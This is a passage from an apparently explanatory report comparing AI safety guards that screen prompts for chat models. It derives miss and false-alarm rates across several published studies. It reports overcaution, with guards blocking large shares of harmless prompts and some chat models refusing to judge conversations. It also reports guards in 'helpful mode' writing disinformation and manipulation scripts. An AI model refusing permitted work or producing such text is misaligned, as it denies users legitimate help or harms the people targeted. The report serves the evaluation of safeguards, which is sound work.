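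The guard added little delay. With target models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, total time rose by 2% to 3% when one prompt in 1,000 was harmful, and by 8% to 10% when one in ten was.

### What advising gains and risks

The main advantage of advising is that a false alarm doesn't end the conversation. Huang and colleagues give two examples, a creative-writing request and a question about reproductive health. In both, the advised model gave an answer that complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models, while a blocking guard that flagged the prompt would have refused. Advice can also help when the guard and the target follow different policies, because the target still applies its own.

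The risk is that the target model ignores the advice. Huang and colleagues derive a limit on the extra danger, using the same guard and target for both methods:

expected harm with advice ≤ expected harm with blocking + *β* × P(flag)

P(flag) is the probability that the guard flags the prompt as harmful, and *β* is an upper limit on the probability that the target still gives a harmful answer after a flag. Harm is on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system forces the target to refuse every prompt labelled harmful, *β* is zero, but the guard is effectively blocking those prompts again.

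Huang and colleagues argue that *β* is very small when refusals are not forced, because a specific explanation should make the target more likely to refuse. But they do not measure *β* or report how often the target gives harmful answers after receiving advice. Their evidence of better answers comes from harmless prompts, so it does not show whether advising is as safe as blocking.

Bergeron's results suggest that *β* can be substantial. When Mistral guarded itself, it raised no objection in 21% of cases, but 29.5% of the adversarial prompts ended in a harmful answer. Even if every missed prompt led to a harmful answer, at least 8.5% of the prompts did so after Mistral had flagged the prompt or the answer. That is about 11% of the flagged cases, and blocking every flagged case would have prevented these harmful answers.

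If a newer target model ignored advice as often as Mistral did, a guard that flagged 86% of adversarial prompts could let through about nine more harmful answers per 100 adversarial prompts by advising the model than by blocking the flagged prompts. Newer models may follow advice better, and an operator can check this by counting harmful answers to flagged prompts. With 1,000 flagged prompts, the true rate of harmful answers is at most 4.3 percentage points above the measured rate, with 95% confidence, according to the formula in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*.

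## A chat model's refusals used as the filter: IBM's comparison of fifteen defences

The Bergeron experiments used 96 adversarial prompts. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, published by IBM researchers in February 2025, compares 15 defences on about 22,000 prompts. Two of the defences rely on the same chat model, Vicuna-13b. One uses Vicuna's refusals as the filter, and the other has Vicuna check each prompt against a written policy. These two filters behave very differently, even though a count of Vicuna's unethical answers would be the same for both.

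The main test set contains 1,844 malicious and 9,543 benign prompts from 18 sources. The malicious prompts include blunt harmful requests, adversarial prompts and attempts to extract a service's hidden instructions. The benign prompts include search-engine questions, everyday instructions and harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. A second set contains 376 malicious and 10,327 benign prompts from nine other sources. This set is most important for judging four small classifiers that the team trained on other prompts from the first 18 sources.

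The other defences include purpose-built guards, commercial moderation services and more elaborate methods based on a chat model. IBM itself makes one of the purpose-built guards, Granite Guardian.

### Refusal as a verdict

Vicuna-13b is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for conversation. The IBM team sent it every prompt and flagged those whose answers contained any of 13 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As a language model". The list also includes "As an" and "Hello!", which can easily appear in a helpful answer, so some of the false alarms may come from the list rather than the model.

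Vicuna refused 63.7% of the malicious prompts and would have let the other 669 or so through. A safety ranking that counted every answer containing none of the 13 phrases as harmful would therefore give Vicuna a harmful-answer rate of 36.3%. The ranking would leave out the benign prompts that Vicuna also refused, about 4.8% of the total.

The test was slightly unfair to Vicuna, because one source consists of prompts that an algorithm had optimised against Vicuna-13b. If the team held out a fifth of that source for testing, as it generally did, the test included about 104 of these prompts. Even if Vicuna refused none of them, its detection rate on the rest would be only about 68%.

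Filtering by refusals is also slow, because the chat model has to write a full answer before the software can search it for a refusal. Vicuna took 5.6 seconds per prompt on the team's hardware, compared with 0.14 seconds for Llama Guard 2, a later version of Meta's purpose-built guard.

### The same model with a written policy

NeMo Guardrails is an NVIDIA toolkit for adding guards to chat services. One of its input filters asks a chat model whether the user's message complies with "company policy". The IBM team extended this policy to cover more kinds of attack and gave it to Vicuna, calling the result a NeMo-inspired filter.

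The extended policy has 14 rules. For example, a message should not use abusive language, spread false information, request unethical or illegal content, or ask the chat model to forget its rules. Vicuna read the policy and the message, then had to answer "YES" or "NO" to whether the message complied. The short reply reduced the time per prompt to about half a second.

The detection rate rose from 63.7% to 84.7%, but precision fell from 0.719 to 0.311. The policy probably explains part of the fall, because it forbids messages that contain code, ask the assistant to run code or share personal information. Ordinary messages often do these things, and the test labels them benign. Even a guard that applied the policy perfectly would therefore have raised false alarms, although the team does not report how many came from these rules.

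The wording of the instruction can have a large effect in other tests as well. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used Llama-3.1-8B to look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that a language model processes. Of the four wordings tested, the one that caught the fewest attacks detected 11% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. The one that caught the most detected 93%, with a false-alarm rate of 18.9%, and in one dataset that wording flagged 91% of the harmless emails. The chat model was the same each time, so its record of refusing unethical requests could not have predicted the difference.

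### Working out the false alarms

The IBM team's summary tables give each defence's detection rate and precision but not its overall false-alarm rate. That rate follows from the other figures. For the NeMo-inspired filter, the steps are:

1. The filter caught 84.7% of the 1,844 malicious prompts, or about 1,562, and missed about 282.
2. Its precision was 0.311, so these 1,562 prompts were 31.1% of everything it flagged. It therefore flagged about 5,022 prompts.
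3. Subtracting the 1,562 malicious prompts leaves about 3,460 benign ones.
4. Dividing 3,460 by the 9,543 benign prompts gives a false-alarm rate of about 36%.

In general, if a test has *H* malicious and *B* benign prompts, and a guard has detection rate *r* and precision *p*,

false-alarm rate = *r* × *H* × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *B*)

The same calculation gives these results for the main set:

| Defence | Detection rate | Precision | Malicious prompts missed | Benign prompts blocked | False-alarm rate |
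|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 91.6% | 0.905 | 155 | 177 | 1.9% |
| NeMo-inspired filter | 84.7% | 0.311 | 282 | 3,460 | 36% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 0.946 | 492 | 77 | 0.8% |
| Vicuna refusals | 63.7% | 0.719 | 669 | 459 | 4.8% |

The derivation agrees with the published accuracy figures. With 282 misses and 3,460 false alarms, the NeMo-inspired filter was right on 67.1% of all prompts, as the team reports.

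An operator who counted only missed malicious prompts would choose the NeMo-inspired filter over Llama Guard 2, and the service would then block more than a third of its harmless prompts. The filter catches about 210 more malicious prompts than Llama Guard 2 but blocks about 3,383 more harmless ones, or about 16 for each additional malicious prompt it catches. If only one prompt in 100 were malicious, it would block about 300 more harmless prompts for each additional malicious one it caught.

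Counting misses does not always lead to a bad choice. Granite Guardian missed the fewest prompts of the four and also had far fewer false alarms than either use of Vicuna.

*Refining Input Guardrails* (Kazemi Rad, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case than the NeMo-inspired filter. Meta's PromptGuard, a purpose-built guard, detected 98.2% of the paper's adversarial prompts but also flagged 99.8% of its harmless ones. Counting only misses would rank it above a specially trained version of Llama 3 that detected 93.2% of the adversarial prompts and flagged 0.8% of the harmless ones. The next version of PromptGuard had the opposite problem in Fomin's test, flagging only 0.4% of harmless prompts but detecting just under half of the adversarial ones.

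### Prompts from other sources

The NeMo-inspired filter's precision fell from 0.311 on the main set to 0.029 on the second, where about 97 of every 100 prompts it flagged were benign. Part of the drop occurred because malicious prompts make up 16% of the main set but 3.5% of the second. Precision falls as malicious prompts become rarer, even if the filter's error rates stay the same. If its error rates had been the same on both sets, its precision on the second would have been about 0.08.

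The rest of the fall comes from worse decisions. The detection rate dropped from 85% to 52%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 36% to about 63%, with roughly 6,500 benign prompts wrongly flagged. On this set, the filter was more likely to flag a benign prompt than a malicious one.

Even here, someone counting only misses would choose the NeMo-inspired filter, with 181, over Llama Guard 2, with 189. But the NeMo-inspired filter blocked more than 28 times as many benign prompts as Llama Guard 2, which blocked about 226.

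Vicuna's refusals also became less useful as a filter. The model refused 46% of the malicious prompts and 8.8% of the benign ones. Up to 100 of the 376 malicious prompts came from a collection in which ChatGPT had refused every prompt. That should have helped a detector based on refusals, but chat models do not necessarily refuse the same requests.

### Small classifiers against larger guards

Three of the classifiers the IBM team trained are based on BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2, small language models that need about half a gigabyte of memory or less. Llama Guard 2 and Granite Guardian each need about 16 gigabytes, and Vicuna needs 26. The fourth classifier is an even simpler model, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), which looks only at the words and punctuation marks in a prompt.

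All four were trained on prompts from the same 18 sources as the main set. The table compares them with two purpose-built guards that the team did not train for this test. The false-alarm rates are again calculated from the published detection rates and precision.

| Defence | Detection rate, main set | False-alarm rate, main set | Detection rate, second set | False-alarm rate, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
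| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 0.4% | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 0.5% | 74.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 0.3% | 75.5% | 1.2% |
| Random forest | 61.8% | 0.1% | 39.6% | under 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian | 91.6% | 1.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 0.8% | 49.7% | 2.2% |

DeBERTa did better than both larger guards on the main set, but it had been trained on the same sources. The second set is a fairer comparison because its prompts come from new sources. On that set, GPT-2 caught more malicious prompts than Llama Guard 2 and raised fewer false alarms. DeBERTa caught slightly fewer than Granite Guardian, with a little over half the false alarms. The random forest missed most of the malicious prompts, although it blocked only about two benign ones.

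The IBM team offers two interpretations of these results. Public collections may already represent the variety of attacks well enough, in which case a small classifier is adequate and costs much less to run. Alternatively, guards based on large language models may handle new attacks better, but the available test data are too limited to show it.

Fomin's experiments are a reason to be cautious about the first reading. He trained simple classifiers on 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts, using a language model's internal activations as it read each prompt. When the test prompts came from the training datasets, the classifiers scored at least 0.996, where 1 means perfect separation of malicious from benign prompts. When he left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, the score fell by 0.08 to 0.165, depending on the language model.

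One possible cause is that a classifier can learn what each dataset looks like. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only office emails, the classifier can give the right verdict just by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 97% of the time.

On the same kind of score, the IBM classifiers lost only 2 to 5 points on the second set. They may have learned more general signs of an attack, but the new sources may also resemble the old ones, since both sets contain adversarial prompts that people had shared online. The team removed duplicates, but similar prompts may have remained.

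But the lost training advantage cannot explain the whole decline. Llama Guard 2's detection rate fell by 24 points between the two sets, more than any of the four classifiers' rates did, although the team had not trained it on either set. The second set may contain harder prompts, or labels that fit Llama Guard 2's policy less well. The comparison therefore does not show which of the team's two interpretations is right.

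Training on the task can also improve a chat model. Kazemi Rad and colleagues tuned four models on 400 labelled prompts with explanations of the right verdict. Before tuning, Llama 3 broke the required output format in 16.8% of its replies, a problem for software that has to read the verdict. One tuned version did so in only 0.3%, and it detected 93.3% of malicious prompts with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, compared with 54.2% and 2.2% for Llama Guard 2. But the malicious training and test prompts came from the same public collections, and the harmless prompts were deliberately easy to tell apart from attacks.

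*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) offers more recent evidence that a trained classifier can beat a much more capable chat model. Its classifier detected 92.1% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 detected 78.3% with a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. The test covered about 14,000 conversations, but the classifier's own developers ran it, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

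### Newer chat models as guards

Vicuna-13b was already old when the IBM study appeared. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested much newer chat models in a comparison of 33 guards from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells guards. The chat models all received the same instruction to judge whether content was harmful, so the test measured classification rather than refusal. But if a provider blocked the request outright, the researchers counted the block as a "harmful" verdict.

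On plainly worded requests, the best chat models and purpose-built guards were about equally accurate. Alibaba's guard Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B detected 94.9% of 1,100 harmful prompts and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b detected 93.5% and flagged 0.3%. The difference in detection was not statistically significant, but Qwen3Guard was faster, taking 0.19 seconds per prompt to gpt-oss-120b's 0.72. The harmless prompts were unambiguous, so these low false-alarm rates may not hold for borderline questions.

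The results were very different for requests in adversarial wording. Waibl and colleagues also put harmless requests into the same disguises and labelled them harmless, so a guard had to judge the request beneath the disguise. These are the average results over four datasets:

| Guard | Type | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Purpose-built | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Chat model | 90.5% | 15.9% |
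| GPT-5.4 | Chat model | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Chat model | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chat model | 76.6% | 25.6% |
| Ministral 3B | Chat model | 74.4% | 29.3% |
| Ministral 14B | Chat model | 68.3% | 9.7% |

Ranking the defences by misses would put Lakera Guard first, although it flagged four out of five harmless requests. That may be acceptable to an operator who wants to block every disguised request, whatever it asks for. The ranking would also place GPT-5.2 above GPT-5.4, and Ministral 3B above the larger Ministral 14B, although GPT-5.2 and Ministral 3B have higher false-alarm rates. Waibl and colleagues conclude that newer or larger chat models from the same developer mostly raise fewer false alarms but do not reliably catch more attacks.

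That pattern may depend on the task. In the test on long conversations, the detection rate rose from 59% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 66% for Sonnet 4.5 and 78% for the larger Opus 4.7. The false-alarm rate also rose, from 3.8% to 4.3% and 5.8%.

The source of the test prompts can also favour one developer's models. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, Ministral 3B led by a wide margin, with a detection rate of about 97%. They had used another model from the Mistral family to write some of the harmful prompts. After they paraphrased those prompts with an unrelated model, Ministral's rate fell to 94%, while the other guards' results barely changed.

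*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six open chat models with four purpose-built guards on balanced sets of harmful and harmless items. The chat models are mostly small and from 2024, but all ten were tested on the same items. On average, the chat models flagged 33% of harmless items and missed 18% of harmful ones. The purpose-built guards flagged between 4% and 19% of harmless items, but two of them missed more harmful items than the chat models did on average. One of the two, Google's ShieldGemma, missed half, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

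On the six sets Hu used for this comparison, Llama-3.1-8B missed about 9% of harmful items, fewer than any of the four purpose-built guards, but flagged about 82% of harmless ones. This false-alarm rate depends partly on the question's format. The models had to choose between option A, "flag", and option B, "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false-alarm rate on one set fell from 97% to 33%, while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 3%.

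Hu also uses a formula for the expected cost of a guard's errors:

*R* = (1 − *π*) × false-alarm rate + *π* × *λ* × miss rate

Here *π* is the share of items that are harmful and *λ* is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B, an open chat model, missed 54% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% and wrongly flagged 19%. If one item in 20 is harmful and both errors are equally bad, OLMo's expected loss is 0.12 and Qwen's is 0.18. At that share of harmful items, Qwen is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

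A filter like the NeMo-inspired one needs to be good at applying a policy written by the operator. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations and policies of about 16 to 33 rules each. A guard had to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke, which is much harder than answering yes or no. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got the full list right in 54% of cases when the rules were independent, 35% when some had exceptions or conditions, and 13% when the policy also used invented concepts.

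Asking about one rule at a time raised the share of exactly correct lists from OpenAI's purpose-built guard gpt-oss-safeguard-120b from 2% to 42% on policies with exceptions and conditions. An operator using a smaller guard might therefore do better to split a long policy into separate questions, although each question needs its own call to the guard.

Some chat models also refused to judge some of the conversations. GPT-5.5 refused in 7.9% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 5.1%, compared with 0.2% for xAI's Grok 4.3. Zhang and colleagues left these cases out of the accuracy scores, but a live service has to decide how to handle them. Treating a refusal as a flag may block harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, while letting the message through may miss a harmful prompt.

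## Ten purpose-built guards tested on published and newly written prompts

Most of the comparisons so far used published prompts, which a guard's developers may also have used for training. In that case, a high score can overstate how well the guard will handle new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for this effect by giving ten open, purpose-built guards 1,300 published prompts and 145 newly written ones. Nine of the guards come from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, and the tenth is a community version of Meta's original Llama Guard.

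The study is a single-author preprint. The rows of its dataset table add up to 610 harmless prompts, but the stated total is 510. The accuracy figures fit 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, so the mistake is probably in the table rather than the results, but it is still a reason to treat the smaller differences with caution.

### Results on all the prompts

The published harmful prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public set of mostly blunt requests, and from two collections of adversarial prompts. Most of the harmless ones were ordinary messages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. Each guard classified each prompt once:

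| Guard | Accuracy | Detection rate | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 82.0% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 78.0% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% | 77.1% | 12.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7% | 44.8% | 10.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 35.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5% | 49.9% | 34.3% |
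| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 4.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 7B (community) | 38.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |

Qwen3Guard led WildGuard by about 35 prompts. Young compared their results prompt by prompt and found that the lead was more than chance. Accuracy is a poor guide to the lower-ranked guards because 64.7% of the test prompts are harmful, so a program that flagged every prompt would have been right that often and ranked fourth.

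The mix of prompts also affects the study's conclusion that smaller guards may work better. Llama Guard 3 1B had a higher accuracy than the 8B version, but it flagged far more prompts, both harmful and harmless. If only one prompt in 100 were harmful, the 8B version would be right on about 96% of prompts and the 1B version on 64%. The 1B version is more accurate only when at least 48% of prompts are harmful. The two ShieldGemma guards are better evidence for the conclusion, since the smaller one's catch rate for harmful prompts was 13 percentage points higher and it wrongly flagged only slightly more harmless ones.

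### The drop on new prompts

The new prompts were less overt than the published ones. Young gives separate results for every guard except the community version of Llama Guard, and all nine were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy dropped the most, from 91.0% to 33.8%, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's dropped the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

These figures are not directly comparable because the two sets contain different shares of harmful prompts. About 800 of the 1,300 published prompts (62%) are harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones (93%). Accuracy on the new set therefore depends almost entirely on catching harmful prompts. A guard that flagged every prompt would score 62% on the published set and 93% on the new one, while a guard that flagged nothing would score 38% and 7%.

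If a guard's error rates were exactly the same on both sets, its accuracy would still change by

0.32 × (detection rate − share of harmless prompts passed)

where 0.32 is the difference between the two shares of harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21.8% of harmful prompts and passed 97.3% of harmless ones, so the formula predicts a drop of about 24 points. The reported drop was 26. Nearly all of it could come from the mix of prompts.

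The detection rates on harmful prompts alone are a fairer comparison. They follow from the published accuracy figures, but only as ranges, because the study does not separate out each guard's results on the ten new harmless prompts:

| Guard | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, published | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
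| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

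Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell by at least 53 points, and the rates of the next two guards fell by at least 31. But the rates of Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may not have fallen at all.

### Whether a small drop makes a good guard

Young concludes that guards should be judged mainly on how well they generalise, rather than on overall accuracy. For services that expect new attacks, he suggests Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or Llama Guard 3 1B may be better choices than Qwen3Guard, because their accuracy dropped least.

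A guard that was weak from the start can also show a small drop. Flagging prompts by tossing a coin would give about 50% accuracy on both sets, with no drop, and would do about as well on the new prompts as the two guards that Young suggests.

The two Granite guards show how the size of the drop can mislead. Version 3.2 lost 6.5 points and version 3.3 lost 37.9, so an operator who chose the one with the smaller drop would install version 3.2. But version 3.3 caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts, its catch rate on the published ones was about 30 points higher, and it made about a third as many errors on harmless prompts. Their accuracy on the new set differed by only four prompts out of 145, which could easily be due to chance.

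The choice between Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and Qwen3Guard is closer. Suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful and resemble the newly written ones. Qwen3Guard would catch about three of the 10 and make errors on 87 harmless prompts. Granite 3.2 would catch about five and make errors on 340. An operator might accept the extra errors to catch more very dangerous requests, but few general services would. If the harmful prompts resembled the published ones, Qwen3Guard would catch nine and Granite 3.2 about five.

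Earlier Granite guards had a related weakness. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) found that these guards seemed robust to altered wording but also flagged harmless prompts altered in the same ways.

Young's more general advice to test guards on prompts that are not public is sound, but such a test also needs enough similar, harmless prompts. Ten are far too few, because a guard that flagged none of them could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of about 26%.

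### What might explain the drop

One possible cause is contamination, meaning that test prompts were also in the training data. Young raises this possibility but acknowledges that the results cannot prove it.

Training on other prompts in the same style would produce a similar pattern, but the guard would then have learned a real, if narrow, skill. Three guards caught more than 80% of the published harmful prompts, while the other six each caught less than 60%. The top three may have been trained on similar material, or they may just be better at recognising overt attacks.

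The new prompts may also have been harder for any guard, whatever its training, because they were less overt and Young wrote them in styles that he expected to succeed. The published prompts varied in difficulty too, with the guards' average error rate between 9% and 28% in the JailbreakBench categories but 57% on adversarial prompts that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023. Those adversarial prompts were not easy for most guards even though they had been public for years.

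Some of the labels are also questionable. The published examples of new prompts that a guard should refuse include an ordinary safety question about household chemicals and a customer's plea for an exception to a returns policy. A general-purpose guard could reasonably pass both. Young reports close agreement on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, but annotators can agree on a standard of harm that differs from a guard's policy. Still, bad labels alone probably don't explain Qwen3Guard's whole decline, because at least 80 of the 135 harmful prompts would have to be mislabelled.

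*GuardNet* (2026) reports a larger drop for a classifier from the security company Protect AI. The classifier's F1 score was 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts that were new to it, which means it caught none of the harmful ones. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation. But Protect AI built the classifier to detect prompt injections, and JailbreakBench consists mainly of plain requests, so the classifier may have failed because the task was different.

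JailbreakBench counts as unseen in that comparison but as public in Young's. Whether a prompt is new to a guard depends on when the developer collected the guard's training data, so a private test set also loses its value once its prompts are published.

A better test of contamination would keep the difficulty constant. Researchers could reword each published prompt, keeping its meaning and degree of openness, and compare the guard's results on the two versions. A large drop on the reworded prompts would suggest that the guard had memorised the originals, while a small drop would suggest that Young's new prompts were harder.

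### The instruction given to the guard

A guard's score also depends on its prompt template, the text that surrounds the user's message and tells the guard what to do with it. Young tested five guards with seven templates each, including templates written for other developers' guards:

| Guard | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
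| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |

Qwen3Guard and Granite 3.3 came first and second with every template, but the order of the other three changed. ShieldGemma-2B scored higher than Nemotron with its own template but almost 10 points lower with a short generic one. It scored highest with a template for Meta's PromptGuard, 6 points above its score with the ShieldGemma template.

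In Young's data, Qwen3Guard varied least between templates but had the largest drop on new prompts. This is a counterexample to his suggestion that a guard whose results vary little between templates may also generalise better to new prompts. Stable results across templates show only that the guard reaches similar verdicts however the question is put, and those verdicts can be consistently wrong.

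The template may also explain why some guards did so poorly in this study. On GuardBench, a leaderboard created by researchers at the European Commission, Llama Guard 3 1B has an F1 score of 78.0 and ShieldGemma-9B 77.4 on more than 30,000 English prompts. On Young's full set, their F1 scores work out to about 65 and 48. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was among the top three guards on GuardBench, according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, but came seventh of ten in Young's test.

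These scores need not match, because the prompts differ. Young gave each guard a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) and used rules to read a verdict from the reply. Either step could also have put a guard at a disadvantage if it departed from the format the guard had learned.

The evidence on Qwen's guards is more consistent. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared 14 guards on 79,331 samples from four public datasets, and a Qwen guard with 4 billion parameters had the highest detection rate, 84%. This supports Qwen's strong results on published prompts but doesn't show how well its guards handle new ones.

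### Guards that answer the request

Two guards sometimes answered the user's message instead of classifying it, a failure that Young calls "helpful mode". This happened in about 197 of Nemotron-Safety-8B's responses (13.6%) and about 160 of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's (11.1%). Young used software to find long, conversational replies and checked a sample by hand.

These percentages include some harmless replies, so they don't measure how often the guards gave harmful answers. For example, the Granite guard wrote a mock news report that coffee makes people immortal, and in another reply described how a company might verify a payment. But Young reports that other replies contained material the guard should have blocked, including finished disinformation articles and scripts for manipulating people.

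Young suspects the cause is that the guards began as general assistants, and certain prompts can bring that behavior back. NVIDIA made its guard by further training the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, according to *llama 3 1 nemotron safety guard 8b v3*. Users are meant to prompt it with an instruction and a list of risks. Young's explanation is plausible, but he did not test it by comparing guards built from chat models with guards built from other models.

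A guard's own harmful answers matter directly if its text can reach anyone. Users of an ordinary input filter never see the guard's reply. The risk is greater if the service shows the guard's explanation to the user or, as in Bergeron, adds the guard's critique to the target model's prompt. An operator of such a service has good reason to count harmful text in the guard's replies. The count should use the guard's normal instruction and output limit.

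The service needs a rule for guard replies that contain no verdict, even if nobody sees those replies. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B shows how much the rule can matter. Young's discussion of errors gives its miss rate as 12.5%, while the main results and a chart imply about 50%. The lower figure probably counts only harmful prompts that the guard explicitly marked as safe, while the higher one also includes replies with no readable verdict. The same explanation fits the two figures for its errors on harmless prompts, 25.7% and about 34%.

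If that is right, a service can get very different results from the same guard:

| Treatment of replies without a verdict | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Let the prompt through | 50% | 26% |
| Block the prompt | 87.5% | 34% |

Under the second rule, Granite 3.2 would detect more harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard does in the main results. Granite's apparent weakness may therefore come partly from the software that read its replies. There would be about 400 unreadable replies, and helpful mode could explain only some of them.

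An operator can avoid many of these cases by making it hard for the guard to write anything but a verdict. Young allowed up to 128 tokens per reply, enough for a paragraph. An operator could set a much lower limit or, as with the original Llama Guard, read only the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe".

### The Artificial Analysis comparison with NVIDIA

The comparison that Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA covers newer guards, and its test includes many more harmless prompts. Each guard classified 7,232 prompts from three public datasets:

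- WildGuardTest supplied 1,699 prompts, some written by people and some by language models.
- ToxicChat supplied 5,083 real messages to a public demonstration of the Vicuna chat model. About 7% of them are toxic.
- XSTest supplied 450 prompts written by hand. Of these, 200 are unsafe, and the other 250 are safe but contain words that often appear in unsafe requests.

Artificial Analysis reports the average of a guard's three F1 scores as its main result, along with the shares of unsafe prompts caught and safe prompts allowed. The average weights the prompt sets equally, which stops the large ToxicChat set from dominating but makes one XSTest prompt count for roughly as much as 11 ToxicChat prompts.

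Like Young's accuracy figures, an F1 score depends on how common harmful prompts are in the test set. A guard that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 score of about 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. An operator would therefore need the separate error rates for harmful and harmless prompts to predict how a guard would behave in another service.

All three datasets have been public since 2023 or 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how the guards handle new prompts. The Allen Institute for AI made both the WildGuardTest dataset and WildGuard, one of the candidates, which could favour WildGuard on a third of the main score. The test covers only prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the guards filter outputs.

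NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result. Four of the 15 models tested are its own, including the one described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (June 2026). Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently, and it published the instructions given to the models, so others can repeat much of the work.

The choice of instructions could still affect the ranking. NVIDIA's guards ran with their built-in or documented templates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 and Google's ShieldGemma are designed to use a policy supplied by the operator, and Artificial Analysis wrote one for these. The policy for ShieldGemma covered more types of harm than the four that Google advertises. ShieldGemma-2B's results changed so much with the template in Young's study that a different policy might have produced a different score here. That would be a problem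 even if NVIDIA had no part in the comparison.

The speed test has a similar limitation. Artificial Analysis ran most of the guards on its own servers with NVIDIA B200-class chips but could reach OpenAI's moderation service only over the internet, so that service's measured delay includes connection time as well as the model's processing time.

White Circle, which sells moderation tools, has a more direct interest in the results of its benchmark, *CircleGuardBench*. The company generated new adversarial prompts instead of relying only on published ones, which reduces the risk of contamination, but it reported that its own two guards beat Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's on all the main measures. It also chose how to combine accuracy and speed into one score, in which a perfectly accurate guard gets at most 0.7 if it is too slow. An operator who can tolerate a delay might rank the same guards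 differently.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a separate ranking, which covers chat models and does not test them as guards. The ranking uses four public tests and an adversarial test of its own. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a model that refused everything could not rank first.

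## How much a guard adds to a model that already refuses: two studies of 2026

The tests of purpose-built guards described so far count every harmful prompt that a guard misses. Many of these misses do no damage, because the target model refuses the prompt anyway. An input filter prevents a harmful answer only when it flags a prompt that the target would have answered.

For a set of *N* harmful prompts, the number of harmful answers that reach the user is

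*N* × *a* × *m*

where *a* is the share of the prompts that the target model answers and *m* is the guard's miss rate on those answered prompts. The guard's results on the prompts that the target refuses do not appear in the formula, although they count towards its detection rate.

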